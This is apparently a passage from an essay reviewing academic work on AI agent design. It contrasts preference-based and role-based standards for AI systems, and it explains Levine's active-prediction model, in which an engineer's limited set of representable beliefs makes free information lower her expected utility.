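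A defender of preferences can reply that people will negotiate standards according to what they want, so the choice of standards still depends on preferences. Standards also leave many choices open. If an assistant may book either a cheap flight with two changes or an expensive direct one, it needs to know which the traveller would prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept both points, because their proposal treats preferences as one consideration within an AI system's role instead of as the thing the system exists to satisfy. Thornley credits them with seeing that designs like his could be used more widely, to build agents that have preferences within each of several contexts but none between them.

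Economists and neuroscientists have also developed rival models, which Levine compares for mathematicians. In both, an agent has a model of the world and chooses a policy. A utility maximiser updates its beliefs exactly, whereas an *active predictor*, the agent in active inference, chooses the closest approximation from the limited set of beliefs it can represent.

The limit on beliefs can make free information harmful even if the agent then chooses the option it thinks has the higher expected utility. Suppose an engineer values her job at 0.7 and can represent only the probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. She initially gives the start-up a 0.5 chance of success, so she stays in her job. A positive result on the weaker test should raise that probability to 0.65, but the closest belief available to her, by Levine's measure, is 0.75. She therefore joins the start-up, although it is worth only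 0.65 to her, and taking the test lowers her average utility from 0.7 to 0.675. Good's proof doesn't apply because it assumes that she updates her probabilities correctly. Levine presents active prediction as a way to model agents with limited computing power, which includes every real agent.
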